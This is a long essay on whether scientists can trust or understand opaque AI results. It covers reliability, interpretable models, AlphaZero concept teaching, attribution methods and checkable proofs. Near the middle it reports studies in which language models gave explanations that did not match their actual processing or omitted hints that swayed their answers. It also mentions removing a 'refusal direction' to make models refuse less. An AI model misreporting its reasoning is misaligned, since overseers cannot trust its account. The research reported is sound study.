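People can depend on some instruments without understanding the physical process by which they work. In a Geiger counter, for example, radiation frees an electron in the gas, that electron frees others, and the cascade produces a detectable charge. Galileo kept improving his telescopes although nobody in his time had an adequate theory of how lenses magnify. He could rely on them because a regular physical process connected the image to the object in front of the telescope.

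Other instruments, such as computer simulations, work by calculation. To justify belief in such an instrument, scientists have to know which principles it applies and under what conditions they hold. A network also calculates, but nobody knows what principles, if any, its weights embody. Duede therefore thinks that scientists can't justify belief in a network as they would belief in a Geiger counter or a simulation.

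Networks may be closer to early thermometers than he allows. People long used mercury thermometers simply because mercury's expansion closely matched the temperature, and a network with fixed weights is normally just as regular. The more important difference may be how easily people can find out where the instrument stops working. A thermometer responds to one quantity, so its maker can test it from freezing to boiling. A network that takes in 150,528 numbers, like the one in the retinal study, has far too many possible inputs for anyone to test across their full range.

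Experts, by contrast, are reliable because they have good grounds for what they say. Suppose a mathematician tells a physicist that a theorem is true. The physicist can't follow the proof, but he knows that reviewers have checked it and that the mathematician is well regarded. In Duede's view, these facts support the theorem only because other mathematicians can evaluate the proof. Even if a network had reasons for its outputs, nobody could evaluate them. Some tools estimate how an output would change if the input were slightly different, and users can guess from this what the network is responding to, but no one has to work out a mathematician's reasons this way.

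This account fits mathematicians better than experts whose skill is in seeing. An experienced radiologist may recognise a tumour before she can say how, and her explanation may be partly guesswork. Belinda Mo, in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026), asks why people accept such explanations from each other when they can't see anyone's reasoning by looking at a brain. Mo answers that experts who give unreliable explanations lose credibility, that communities can expel them for misconduct, and that colleagues can ask them further questions. If Mo is right, people trust experts partly because of social arrangements that don't yet cover machines, and not because human thinking is transparent.

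### Trusting ropes and programs

Nguyen accepts Baier's view that the possibility of betrayal is a sign of trust, but he thinks objects can betray people too. Climbers say they trust a rope, and they feel something much sharper than disappointment if it fails. On Nguyen's account, to trust something is to have an unquestioning attitude to it, which means relying on it without stopping to wonder whether it will work. He would say that a walker trusts a firm path when she walks along it thinking about something else. If she has to cross a muddy field full of gopher holes and examines the ground before each step, he would say she merely relies on it.

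Nguyen thinks people feel betrayed when something they trust fails because they have made it part of how they think and act. Someone who follows her online calendar without question uses it much as she uses her memory, and if it fails she feels let down, as she would if her own hands shook. Nguyen doesn't claim that this is the only kind of trust, or that anyone can blame an object such as a rope. He thinks people need this kind of trust because they have no time to question everything. But in the New Statesman (2021), he writes that trust creates openings into a person's mind that are both enormously efficient and dangerous.

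Nguyen is surely right that people treat programs in this way, but it doesn't follow that they should. Jonathan Tallant also argues that people really do trust objects, but he warns against it in the title of his paper, *You can trust the ladder, but you shouldn't*. Koskinen similarly distinguishes whether a scientist can feel trust in an instrument from whether she has good grounds for relying on it. A doctor who has stopped questioning a program trusts it in Nguyen's sense, even if nobody ever tested it.

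In 2023, Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp offered an account of what would make trust in machines appropriate. They argued that being trustworthy means being disposed to meet one's obligations. People get many of their obligations from promises and roles, while a machine gets its obligations from its function, in the same sense that a heart ought to pump blood. On this account, a program for finding tumours doesn't need goodwill to be trustworthy, and it is trustworthy to the extent that it is disposed to find them as it should.

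The account explains why being reliable at something isn't enough to make a machine trustworthy. A network might reliably identify which hospital a scan came from without being a trustworthy detector of tumours. Still, the obligations the account gives to machines are thinner than the ones people have. Nobody blames a heart for stopping, but a patient would have reason to resent a doctor who broke a promise.

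### Whether established reliability is enough

In *Of opaque oracles*, Ortmann replies to Koskinen that scientists who depend on an opaque system need evidence that it is reliable for their purpose, but don't need to trust it or anyone who understands its workings. The main example is AlphaFold2, a DeepMind network that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Biologists use it constantly, though nobody can fully explain how it makes its predictions.

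Biologists can responsibly rely on AlphaFold2 because other people have tested it. In 2020, DeepMind entered it in a competition in which teams predict the shapes of proteins before laboratories release their findings, so the entrants couldn't look up the answers. Independent assessors then compared the predictions with the laboratories' results. Ortmann grants that biologists have to trust the researchers who carry out such evaluations to do them properly.

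This keeps Hardwig's chain of authority but ends it with a different kind of expert. The assessor can explain why people should expect AlphaFold2's predictions to be right, even though she can't explain why it predicted a particular shape. She can also show people the test results, and can lose her reputation if she has falsified them.

Ortmann's claim applies only to contexts in which someone has established the system's reliability, and such contexts can be narrow. Mo cites a 2025 analysis of 74 structures from a large family of receptors, proteins that receive signals for cells. AlphaFold3, a later version, predicted the overall shape of the receptors accurately but often misplaced the small molecules that bind to them. Drugs are often small molecules of this kind, so a drug designer who relied on AlphaFold3's record with overall shapes could make serious mistakes.

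Heidari and Mohseni reply to Ortmann that reliability may be enough for knowledge but not for understanding, and that AI systems still can't answer to the scientific community for their judgments. Comparing a person and a machine that are equally reliable helps show how much difference answerability makes.

### A radiologist and a program

Suppose a radiologist and a program read the same 1,000 chest scans and each get 50 wrong. Both miss the same number of tumours and raise the same number of false alarms. Does the hospital have any reason to treat them differently?

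The radiologist presumably wants her patients to live. Even if she doesn't care about them personally, she may want to do her job well, and the philosopher Onora O'Neill has pointed out that patients can trust a doctor for her professionalism alone. Her error rate on the 1,000 scans already reflects any good these motives did, so they are no reason to prefer her for similar scans. They matter more when something comes up that nobody asked about. If she notices a broken rib while looking for tumours, or sees that the scan can't belong to the patient named on it, she will probably tell someone, whereas a program that only detects tumours won't. But a radiologist who fears lawsuits may send healthy patients for needless biopsies. The program has no such fear, although the company that sells it has its own motives.

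She can also lose her licence if she is careless, which gives her a reason to keep taking care and gives the hospital some reason to expect her error rate to stay where it is. The hospital can stop using the program, but that prospect won't make the program more careful. A program with fixed weights doesn't get bored or tired, though, so it has less need of a deterrent. Its error rate is likely to change when the scans change or the company updates the software, and the threat of losing customers can give the company a reason to watch for this.

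The radiologist and the program may differ more in how well they flag doubtful readings, and this can make one much more useful than the other even if their error rates are equal. Suppose the radiologist marks 100 of her 1,000 readings as uncertain, and 40 of her 50 errors are among them. If a colleague rereads those 100 scans and corrects the errors, 10 errors remain. Now suppose the program also makes 50 errors and marks 100 readings, but its confidence scores are no better than chance. Only about five of its errors will be among the marked readings, so about 45 will remain after the colleague rereads the same number of scans.

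Many programs do give confidence scores, and a good program might flag its errors better than the radiologist does, so this difference between people and machines isn't fixed. But the scores need testing as well. Mo mentions evidence that AlphaFold's high-confidence predictions contain errors that the scores don't reveal. The radiologist can also say why she is unsure, for example because a rib is hiding part of the lung, and her colleague can then order a different scan.

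Finally, the radiologist can answer for her mistakes. A patient whose tumour she missed can ask what she saw, and she can show him the place on the scan, admit that she should have looked again, and apologise. If the program missed the tumour, hospital staff can explain how they tested it and why they decided to use it, but perhaps nobody can say why it failed in his case. (Legal liability is a separate question.) The patient has lost something that matters, even though an explanation wouldn't have made the tumour easier to find. But if the program got only 20 scans wrong, and missed fewer tumours, many patients would choose it over a radiologist who could explain her 50 errors.

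### Without the word "trust"

Much of the disagreement is about what to call these attitudes. Baier keeps the word "trust" for relations between people, while Nguyen extends it to ropes and calendars but agrees that trust between people is different. Either could adopt the other's vocabulary without changing their mind about what networks can do. There may be practical reasons to prefer one usage. *Foundation models for research* recommends saying that scientists trust people and organisations but rely on AI models, to keep it clear who is responsible. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't help a doctor decide whether to act on a diagnosis.

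Koskinen and Ortmann would still disagree if everyone stopped using the word "trust". Both think that scientists who use opaque systems depend on other people's honesty, but Koskinen wants someone to know how the system works, while Ortmann thinks it is enough to know how well it works in a given context. Ortmann seems to be right about cases that closely resemble the ones in a good test. The assessors of AlphaFold2 had evidence that its predictions were accurate, and for proteins like those they tested, a biologist has little need for someone who can explain the model's weights.

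Koskinen's demand matters more when a case differs from the tested ones, because a tester can report only on the conditions she thought of. How serious this limit is depends on how much people can learn about a system by testing it, which no definition of trust will settle.

The radiologist's ability to answer for her mistakes would also still matter, but more to some people than to others. A biologist who uses a prediction to choose her next experiment may need no explanation, because the experiment will show whether the prediction was wrong. A patient deciding whether to have a lung removed has no such safe way to check the recommendation, and he can reasonably want someone to answer for it.

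## The view that machine findings can be made understandable

The patient deciding whether to have a lung removed would be better informed if his doctors could find out what the program had detected in his scan and check it themselves. Some researchers expect that people will usually be able to do this. They think it is premature to choose between trusting a machine's result and insisting on understanding it, because people can often translate the result into terms they can use.

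Chemists have already made sense of some surprising results from computers. When researchers used a computer to search for the ways ammonia can pack together under high pressure, they expected a dense crystal of ammonia molecules (NH₃), but the search found alternating layers of NH₂ and NH₄. The researchers recognised this as a familiar reaction between acids and bases, in which a hydrogen nucleus passes from one molecule to another. Chemists now apply the idea to other materials under pressure without running a simulation. *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (Krenn, Pollice and colleagues, 2022) includes this example among dozens collected from scientists who had learned something new with a computer's help.

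### Krenn's test

Krenn's group follow the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks, who hold that scientists understand a phenomenon if they have a theory of it whose characteristic consequences they can recognise without exact calculation. For example, someone who understands gases can tell without working out the pressure that a sealed tin may burst in a fire. AlphaFold gives biologists protein structures but no theory of this kind, so Krenn's group call it an oracle.

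They then say that people would judge a machine's understanding as they judge each other's, by whether it could pass that understanding on to a human expert. In their test, a teacher, who may be a person or a machine, explains a theory to a human student. A referee then questions the teacher and the student separately. If the referee finds no difference in the quality of their explanations across a range of situations, the teacher counts as having understood the theory. As of 2022, the group had found no machine that had gained new scientific understanding by itself.

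Krenn and colleagues believe that a machine that truly understands something should always be able to explain it to a person, even if the subject is far beyond what experts now know. Schwartz rejects this claim, and Krenn and colleagues offer little argument for it. Their test can't settle the matter, since a student might fail only because the machine taught poorly or because the student needed ten more years of study. The test also doesn't depend on whether the theory is true, so a machine could pass by teaching a false one well, such as an explanation of why goat's blood splits diamonds.

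I think the test is more useful for measuring translation than for defining machine understanding, because doctors and physicists care about what the student can do after the lesson.

### Models that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks that people often have nothing to translate if they build an interpretable model in the first place. She made the case in a 2019 article, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions…*, which urges people to use interpretable models. One of her examples comes from a program that searches for the best short list of rules. From criminal records in Broward County, Florida, it produced a list that predicts another arrest within two years for three groups:

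- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences
- anyone with more than three previous offences.

The list predicts no arrest for everyone else, and it was about as accurate as COMPAS, the secret program that American courts use. A prisoner could see which rule applied to him, and if the court had miscounted his offences, he could point that out. He could also object to being judged by his age, which is hard to do if nobody will say whether age counted.

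Alex London warned that choosing simpler models could give some patients worse diagnoses. Rudin replies that simpler models need not be less accurate, at least when each variable in the data has a clear meaning, such as age or number of offences. When outcomes are partly a matter of chance, many different models fit the data about equally well, and if there are enough of them, one is likely to be simple.

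This is a good argument for looking for a simple model, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists. Re-arrest is hard to predict by any method, so a complicated model can do little better than a simple one. Photographs are harder, because a single pixel means almost nothing. Rudin's group has built image networks that work by comparison. A user can see, for example, that a network labelled a bird a sparrow because its head resembled the head in a particular training photograph. But it may still be unclear why the network treated the two heads as alike. For the retina, the formula with 42 measurements chosen by people still performs much worse than the best networks. In practice, the only way to learn how much accuracy is lost by using a readable model on a given task is to build the best one possible and compare.

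### Short equations

In ordinary curve-fitting, a person chooses the form of an equation and the computer finds the numbers in it. In symbolic regression, the computer searches for the form as well. The number of possible equations grows so fast with their length that trying them all soon becomes impractical. AI Feynman, a program that Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark published in 2020, avoids this by breaking the problem into smaller ones.

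Suppose the program has a table of the gravitational force between two bodies in many different arrangements. The table has nine other columns: the gravitational constant, the two masses, and three coordinates for each body. The program goes through these steps:

1. It uses the units. An equation can't add a mass to a length, so the program can combine the nine columns into six pure numbers.
2. It trains a neural network on the table, which lets it estimate the force for arrangements the table doesn't contain.
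3. It tries changing the inputs in the network. Moving both bodies the same distance doesn't change the force, so only the differences between coordinates matter. This reduces six numbers to four.
4. It finds that the part of the equation containing the masses simply multiplies the part containing the distances, so it can solve the two parts separately. Both are now simple enough to fit by standard methods.

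The result is Newton's law of gravitation. Nobody could read the neural network that helped to find it, but the network is no longer needed, because anyone with school physics can understand the equation. Udrescu and Tegmark tested the program on 100 equations from Richard Feynman's physics lectures. It found all of them, while the best earlier software found 71.

These tests favored the program because Udrescu and Tegmark had generated the data from short equations, so there was always one to find. Krenn and colleagues also warn that people trying to rediscover a law know what they are looking for and may build hints into the program without noticing. They describe a harder test, in which researchers trained a network on 30 years of real observations to predict the motions of planets and moons, then fitted equations to what it had learned. The researchers recovered Newton's law and the correct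 masses, but they had to assume several symmetries and other physical laws at the start.

A physicist can do much more with an equation than with a neural network, such as work out the equation's consequences for a new planet or see where it stops making sense. But an equation doesn't necessarily explain why it holds. For example, Newton could not say why masses attract each other.

### Simple structure in large data sets

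The physicist Jesse Thaler, who in 2021 directed the AI institute where Schwartz and Golubeva worked, is more hopeful than Schwartz. In *Designing an AI physicist*, Thaler (2021) argues that people will be able to trust AI in physics if they teach it to think like a physicist, for instance by building known symmetries into a network. In the slides for a later talk, *Interpretable Machine Learning for Particle Physics*, Thaler (2024) sets the practical goal of finding "low-rank structures in high-dimensional datasets".

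A table has low rank if a few underlying quantities are enough to reproduce it. Suppose 1,000 pupils each take 50 tests, which gives 50,000 marks. If each mark depends almost entirely on the pupil's verbal and numerical skill and on how much the test requires of each, then two numbers for each pupil and two for each test are enough. That is 2,100 numbers in place of 50,000, and a teacher can say what each one means. If many machine results are like these marks, they depend on only a few quantities even though they look high-dimensional.

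One way to search for such structure is to force a network to pass everything it uses through a narrow layer of two or three numbers. In *Machine Learning Discoveries and Scientific Understanding in Particle Physics*, Boge and de Regt describe such networks, built by Raban Iten and colleagues. One learned to predict the swing of a simulated pendulum from its earlier positions. Its narrow layer held the two constants in the pendulum's equation, which nobody had given it. Another learned to predict where the sun and planets would appear from Earth, and its narrow layer held angles measured from the sun. Thaler recommends designing networks this way, so that people can interpret them, and calls the approach "active interpretability".

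To understand what a network has learned, someone still has to recognise the quantities it uses. Boge and de Regt give the example of a network that learned to pick out signs of a hypothetical new particle. Researchers suspected that it was calculating the particle's mass from the raw measurements, although mass was not one of its inputs. When they adjusted the data so that mass no longer distinguished the new particle from the background, the network began to fail, which was good evidence that they were right. But they knew what to remove only because physicists already had the concept of mass. They wouldn't have known what to remove if the network had depended on a quantity that no physicist had defined.

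Thaler is also optimistic because, as networks get wider and deeper, a small number of quantities seems to be enough to describe their behaviour, much as temperature and pressure describe a gas with countless molecules. If so, people may come to understand how large networks behave in general. But a network's findings about jets might still not be simple, just as someone who knows a gas's temperature still doesn't know where a particular molecule is.

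### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's ideas

The most direct attempt to teach people what a machine has discovered comes from chess. AlphaZero, a program made by DeepMind, learned the game by playing against itself and became much stronger than any person. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) showed that many human chess concepts could be read from the program's network, though AlphaZero had never seen a human game. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people didn't have.

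When AlphaZero chooses a move, it explores many possible continuations and rates one highest. The researchers recorded the network's internal activity along that continuation and along others it rated lower. They then looked for a set of weights for this activity, using as few parts of the network as possible, that scored the top-rated continuation at least as high as the others at every step. They treated each such set of weights as a candidate concept.

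Many candidates were ideas that people already knew, or patterns that fitted only one position, so the researchers filtered them. First they tried to teach each concept to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero using example positions, and checked whether that version did better on new positions. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the rest because patterns in human games explained them too well.

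The pupils in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, a 2023 preprint, were four grandmasters with past or current world titles: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each was given three or four concepts and first tried to find the best move in four puzzles per concept. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, but no explanation in words. Finally, they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The paper doesn't identify which player got which score.

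| Grandmaster | Before instruction | After instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to its natural square. AlphaZero moved it further, to a square where Black could chase it away with a pawn, and then brought it back to the natural square. This apparent waste of time provoked a pawn move that weakened the protection around Black's king. In one continuation, White could then give up the queen, the most valuable piece, for a knight and a bishop and still come out ahead. Without the weakness, the same sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before instruction and two of the four new ones after it.

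Schut's group call the study a proof of concept, which seems right. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, fell on two and stayed the same on three. The group report that the average gain was statistically significant. But if instruction had made no difference and each change were as likely to be up as down, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would happen about one time in nine. The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who practised on other difficult puzzles. The group acknowledge that the players may simply have learned to look for strange moves, although players this good do that anyway. But the scoring may also have been too strict, since grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another.

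It is also unclear how much the grandmasters understood. They could apply the concepts to new positions, which is one sign of understanding, and they explained some of the moves in their comments. But nobody has managed to state the concepts properly. Schut and colleagues say that labels tend to oversimplify the concepts, and that people may not immediately see what the positions for one concept have in common. The players may have learned to recognise the concepts without being able to say how, much as people recognise a voice. AlphaZero couldn't take Krenn's test, because it can show its calculations but can't answer a referee's questions about them.

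The study doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's skill people could learn, because the researchers chose concepts that were easy to teach to another network. Some of that skill is sheer calculation, which, as Schut and colleagues note, people can't learn from a lesson.

### Reading concepts inside language models

Researchers use similar methods to find concepts in networks that produce pictures or text, and they can check their findings by changing the network's activity. David Bau and colleagues studied a network that generated pictures of scenes such as churches, and found units that were active where there were trees. As they switched these units off, the trees disappeared from the pictures. Andy Arditi and colleagues found a direction in the activity of language models that corresponds to refusing a request. Removing it made the models refuse much less, and adding it made them refuse more.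 These experiments are better evidence than an observed resemblance, because a wrong label would probably predict the wrong effect.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic used a method of this kind to follow several steps of a language model's processing. In one example, they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found activity that represented Texas and then contributed to the answer, Austin. When they replaced it with activity representing California, the answer changed to Sacramento. They said the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

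Natural language autoencoders, a newer technique, translate a model's internal activity into ordinary sentences. Pierucci and colleagues explain that one part of the system writes a description of the activity and another tries to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. The more accurate the reconstruction, the more information the description has preserved. However, this accuracy measures how much a machine can recover from the description, and a person reading it may learn less.

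Pierucci's group also point out a bias in this field, where researchers usually begin with a concept they already have, such as refusal or deception, and search the model for it. Their successes show that models share many concepts with people, but give little indication of how much else the models contain. Another recent method picks out the part of a model's activity that makes particular words more likely later in its output. Its inventors call this part J-space. Because J-space is only part of the activity, the model's answers may also depend on things it cannot put into words.

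### Evidence linking a model to the world

Researchers who could read every concept inside a network that detects skin cancer would understand the network, but they might not understand skin cancer. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), the philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that link uncertainty limits what people can understand with such a model more than opacity does. Link uncertainty is her term for a lack of evidence connecting what the model has learned to the thing it is supposed to be about.

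She argues that people often don't need to know how a program works inside. Someone who uses a program to multiply the whole numbers from 1 to 10 doesn't need to know the order in which it multiplies them. A network that identifies skin cancer is far more complicated, but doctors have long known, from plenty of evidence, that a mole's appearance is related to whether it is cancerous. So the network can help them understand which moles need treatment, even if they can't follow its calculations.

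Sullivan contrasts this with a network that two researchers trained in 2017 to guess from dating-site photographs whether people were gay or straight. They suggested that hormones before birth affect both sexual orientation and the shape of the face. But the network could have been using hairstyles, glasses or the angle of the camera, and the evidence for the hormone theory was weak. Reading the network's weights wouldn't have strengthened that evidence.

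The Vancouver group's work on retinas was worth doing for the reason Sullivan gives. The group started with clues about a network and tested its hypotheses on new photographs, which produced findings about retinas that do not depend on the network.

But opacity may matter more than Sullivan allows. If a dermatologist knows only that a network can identify cancers from photographs, she has learned that the photographs contain enough information, but not what that information is. She can't say which of two similar moles is more worrying or why. Strong evidence that appearance is linked to cancer doesn't tell her which aspects of appearance the network uses, and she needs some idea of those as well.

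### Explanations that don't match the model

Post-hoc explanations are meant to show how a model reached its output, but they can be wrong about the model. Two popular methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, give each input a score for its contribution to an output. The scores must add up to the difference between the model's output for the case being explained and its average or baseline output. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) showed that this requirement makes the scores unreliable for some of the questions people want to answer with them.

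Suppose, for example, that a bank's program scores loan applicants by income alone. An applicant who earns £40,000 gets 70 points, and the average applicant gets 50. The contributions must add up to the difference, so income gets a contribution of +20. This doesn't show whether earning more would raise her score, though she might read it that way. The program could give either 80 or 60 points at £45,000, and her explanation would still be +20, because the contribution compares her with the average applicant and doesn't describe how scores change near her own income.

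Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the same problem affects models with many inputs, provided they are flexible enough, as most neural networks are. A user who has only the contributions can't be sure of beating a random guess about whether raising an input would raise the output, or whether the model is sensitive to that input at all. The methods might still do better on real networks, so the group tested them on eight standard data sets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as random guessing almost every time. Some simpler methods did much better on tables of data, but none did on images.

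*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) adds a proof that scoring inputs one at a time can fail even for very simple models if the inputs are correlated, and shows that scoring groups of inputs together can work. Bilodeau's group recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times to find out. The loan applicant could ask the bank to run the program again with an income of £45,000. This would answer her question, but each run would show her the effect of only one change.

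Language models can explain their answers in words, but these explanations can be wrong too. When the Anthropic researchers examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, they found that one line of processing estimated the total while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model instead described carrying the one, as schoolchildren learn to do.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, another 2025 study by Anthropic researchers, tested models that write out their reasoning before answering. The researchers added hints about the answer to some questions and looked at cases where the hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Newer models may reveal their reasons more often, but a fluent explanation is not enough to show how a model reached its answer.

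In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, the philosopher Andrés Páez (2019) argues that an explanation can be useful without being entirely faithful, since scientists also gain understanding from models and idealisations that are literally false. A map of an underground railway distorts distances and directions, but passengers understand the network better with it than with an accurate survey. This is a fair defence of approximation, but passengers know what the map gets right, and anyone who used it to plan a walk between two stations could badly misjudge the distance. A simplified account of a neural network likewise needs testing on the questions people will use it to answer.

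### What translation leaves out

Even a faithful translation may recover only part of what made the machine useful. Suppose people score b on a task before they learn anything from the machine and t afterwards, while the machine scores m. The share of the machine's advantage that they have recovered is

(t − b) / (m − b).

On the chess puzzles, the grandmasters' score rose from 25% to 47%. AlphaZero scored 100% because its own move counted as correct, so the grandmasters made up 22 of the 75 points separating them from it, or about 29%. For jets from W bosons, physicists recovered all of the machine's advantage by adding one formula. For top jets, the twelve variables nearly matched the best network of 2019 but let through almost twice as many unwanted jets as PELICAN, a later network.

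Some of the missing share may consist of patterns that people don't notice. Boge and de Regt describe an experiment by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who altered a set of training images so that the only useful patterns left were ones that a little noise can destroy. A network trained on these images still did well on ordinary pictures. If a network's advantage comes mostly from such patterns, a list of visible features won't recover much of it.

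Schwartz expects the remainder that people cannot understand to grow as machines improve, while Krenn's group expect machines to become better at explaining. Both could be right, because a better system may find subtler patterns and also give better explanations. Researchers could separate the two effects by having each new system explain the same old result, such as what the 2019 network used to identify top jets. If people learned more from each new system's explanation in the same lesson time, the explanations would be improving. Researchers could then measure the share that people recover from each new system's own results. If that share kept falling while explanations of the old result improved, Schwartz would be right about the remainder.

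Recording how long people take to catch up would also help. A steady delay would mean that people eventually understand each result, though never the latest one, while a delay that grew with each new system would suggest that results were moving beyond what people can understand. Tasks with a known limit on performance would be especially useful. A machine close to the limit can't improve much more, so its progress couldn't explain why people still failed to catch up. Physicists took about three years to match the best top-jet network of 2019 with variables they could name, but one delay can't show whether the next will be longer.

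## Whether a result can be checked without being understood

People can sometimes tell that a machine's result is right before they understand it. In July 2026, mathematicians learned of a counterexample to the three-dimensional Jacobian conjecture that someone had found with the AI model Fable. According to the conjecture, any map built from polynomials that meets a certain condition has an inverse of the same kind. Chuma and colleagues report that a brief calculation can verify the counterexample. But the construction looked like a "massive miracle" to Terence Tao, who wrote out an explanation of it as an exercise for himself.

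Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 may take dozens of trial divisions, but checking that 83 and 97 work takes only one multiplication and doesn't require knowing how anyone found them.

A check like this multiplication shows that a particular answer is right, even if the numbers came from a program that is usually wrong. Reliabilists rely instead on how often a method has been right in the past.

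### Checking a matrix product

In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a test for matrix multiplication that shows how much work a check can save. To multiply two matrices, or tables of numbers, A and B, a computer pairs each row of A with each column of B, multiplies the matching entries and adds the products. If both tables have 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, the answer has a million entries and each takes 1,000 multiplications, so the ordinary method needs a billion multiplications.

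Suppose a company does this work and returns a table C, which it says is the product AB. The customer can check it as follows:

1. Toss a coin 1,000 times and write the results as a column of 0s and 1s, called r.
2. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the result, which gives A(Br).
3. Multiply C by r.
4. Reject C if the two columns differ. If they agree, toss the coins again and repeat.

A correct C always passes, because A(Br) is the same as (AB)r. A wrong C passes a round with probability at most 1/2. Let D be the table of errors, AB − C. C passes only if Dr is zero in every row. Since C is wrong, D has a nonzero entry d, say in column j. In that row, Dr equals d times the jth coin plus terms that don't involve the jth coin. Suppose the customer tosses the jth coin last. The toss either adds d to the total or leaves it unchanged, and these two totals can't both be zero, so C fails for at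 least one side of the coin.

A small case shows the test at work. Let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but suppose the company's table has 51 as its last entry. There are four equally likely ways for the two coins to land:

| r | A(Br) | Cr | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | error missed |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | error missed |
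| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | error caught |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | error caught |

Each round halves the chance that a wrong table goes undetected, so after 20 rounds it is at most one in 1,048,576. For the large tables, a round takes about three million multiplications, so 20 rounds take about 60 million, roughly a seventeenth of the billion. The saving grows with the size of the tables. If they were ten times as wide, the check would take less than 1% of the work.

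The odds in Freivalds's test come from the customer's own coin flips, so they hold even if the company is careless or dishonest, as long as it can't predict the flips. The accuracy of a retinal network, by contrast, depends on whose eyes are in the photographs. But a customer who accepts C after 20 rounds still doesn't know why any of its million entries has the value it has.

### Being convinced and learning nothing else

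In the 1980s, computer scientists extended this idea to conversations. In an interactive proof, a checker with limited computing power questions a prover whose computing power may be unlimited. Suppose a colour-blind man has two balls that look identical to him, and a friend tells him that one is red and the other green. He hides them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them to her and asks whether he did. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be less than one in a million. If she gets all 20 right, he has excellent grounds for believing that the colours differ, even though he can't see the difference.

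In an interactive proof, a checker tests a prover's claim by asking questions. Adi Shamir's work in 1990 implies that a powerful prover could convince someone with a modest computer that White can force a win in a complicated board game, provided the game's length is suitably limited. The checker could not examine every line of play, but well-chosen random questions would almost certainly expose a false claim.

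Some of these proofs reveal only that the claim is true. The colour-blind man learns that the balls differ, but not which of them is red. He learns nothing new from his friend's answers, because he already knew each time whether he had swapped the balls, so he could have written out the whole conversation without her. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff used this idea in 1985 to define a zero-knowledge proof, in which the checker could have produced a realistic record of the conversation without help. The record wouldn't convince anyone else, but the man is convinced because he knows that his friend couldn't see the swaps.

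A year later, Micali, Oded Goldreich and Avi Wigderson showed that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, any statement with a proof that a computer can check in reasonable time also has a zero-knowledge proof. So a machine that had found a formal proof of a conjecture could, in principle, convince mathematicians that the proof existed without revealing anything about how it worked.

A person can be certain of a result while understanding almost nothing about it, but someone still has to understand the check. In the example with the balls, the man has to see why his friend couldn't have cheated. A customer who uses Freivalds's test has to follow the argument about the last coin or trust people who have followed it. These arguments take a few lines, while the result being checked may be far too long for anyone to read.

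### Two proofs too long to read

Mathematicians first faced this problem in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken announced a proof of the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough for any flat map if countries that share a border must have different colours. Appel and Haken showed that every map must contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries. They then used a computer to show that the smallest map needing five colours, if there were one, couldn't contain any of these arrangements. This took more than 1,000 hours of computing, and nobody could repeat it by hand.

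The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in 1979 that the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem changed what mathematicians meant by a proof. Mathematicians had been able to survey a proof from beginning to end, but nobody had surveyed this one. People believed the theorem partly because they believed that computers work, which is the sort of evidence a physicist uses. Tymoczko imagined a community of mathematicians on Mars that includes a genius called Simon. After many brilliant proofs, Simon starts announcing results whose proofs are too long to write down. His colleagues add them to their textbooks because "Simon says". Tymoczko asked how trusting the computer was different.

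One reply is that mathematicians have always relied on evidence of this sort. Anyone checking a 100-page proof by hand depends on memory, notes and colleagues, all of which can fail. The philosopher Paul Teller argued that being able to survey a proof helps people check it but isn't part of what makes it a proof.

The computer's work was also easier to test than Simon's, because other people could write their own programs. In the 1990s, four mathematicians did so and cut the number of arrangements to 633. In 2005, Georges Gonthier announced a version that a proof assistant had checked in full, including the computer calculations. Belief in the theorem does depend on machines, as Tymoczko argued, but people who doubted one machine's result could check it with another.

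The Kepler conjecture gave mathematicians more trouble. In 1611, Johannes Kepler claimed that no way of packing equal balls fills more space than a greengrocer's pyramid of oranges, which fills about 74%. That figure is easy to check, but showing that no other packing beats it is very hard. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, completed with his student Samuel Ferguson. It consisted of about 300 pages of text and three gigabytes of programs and data.

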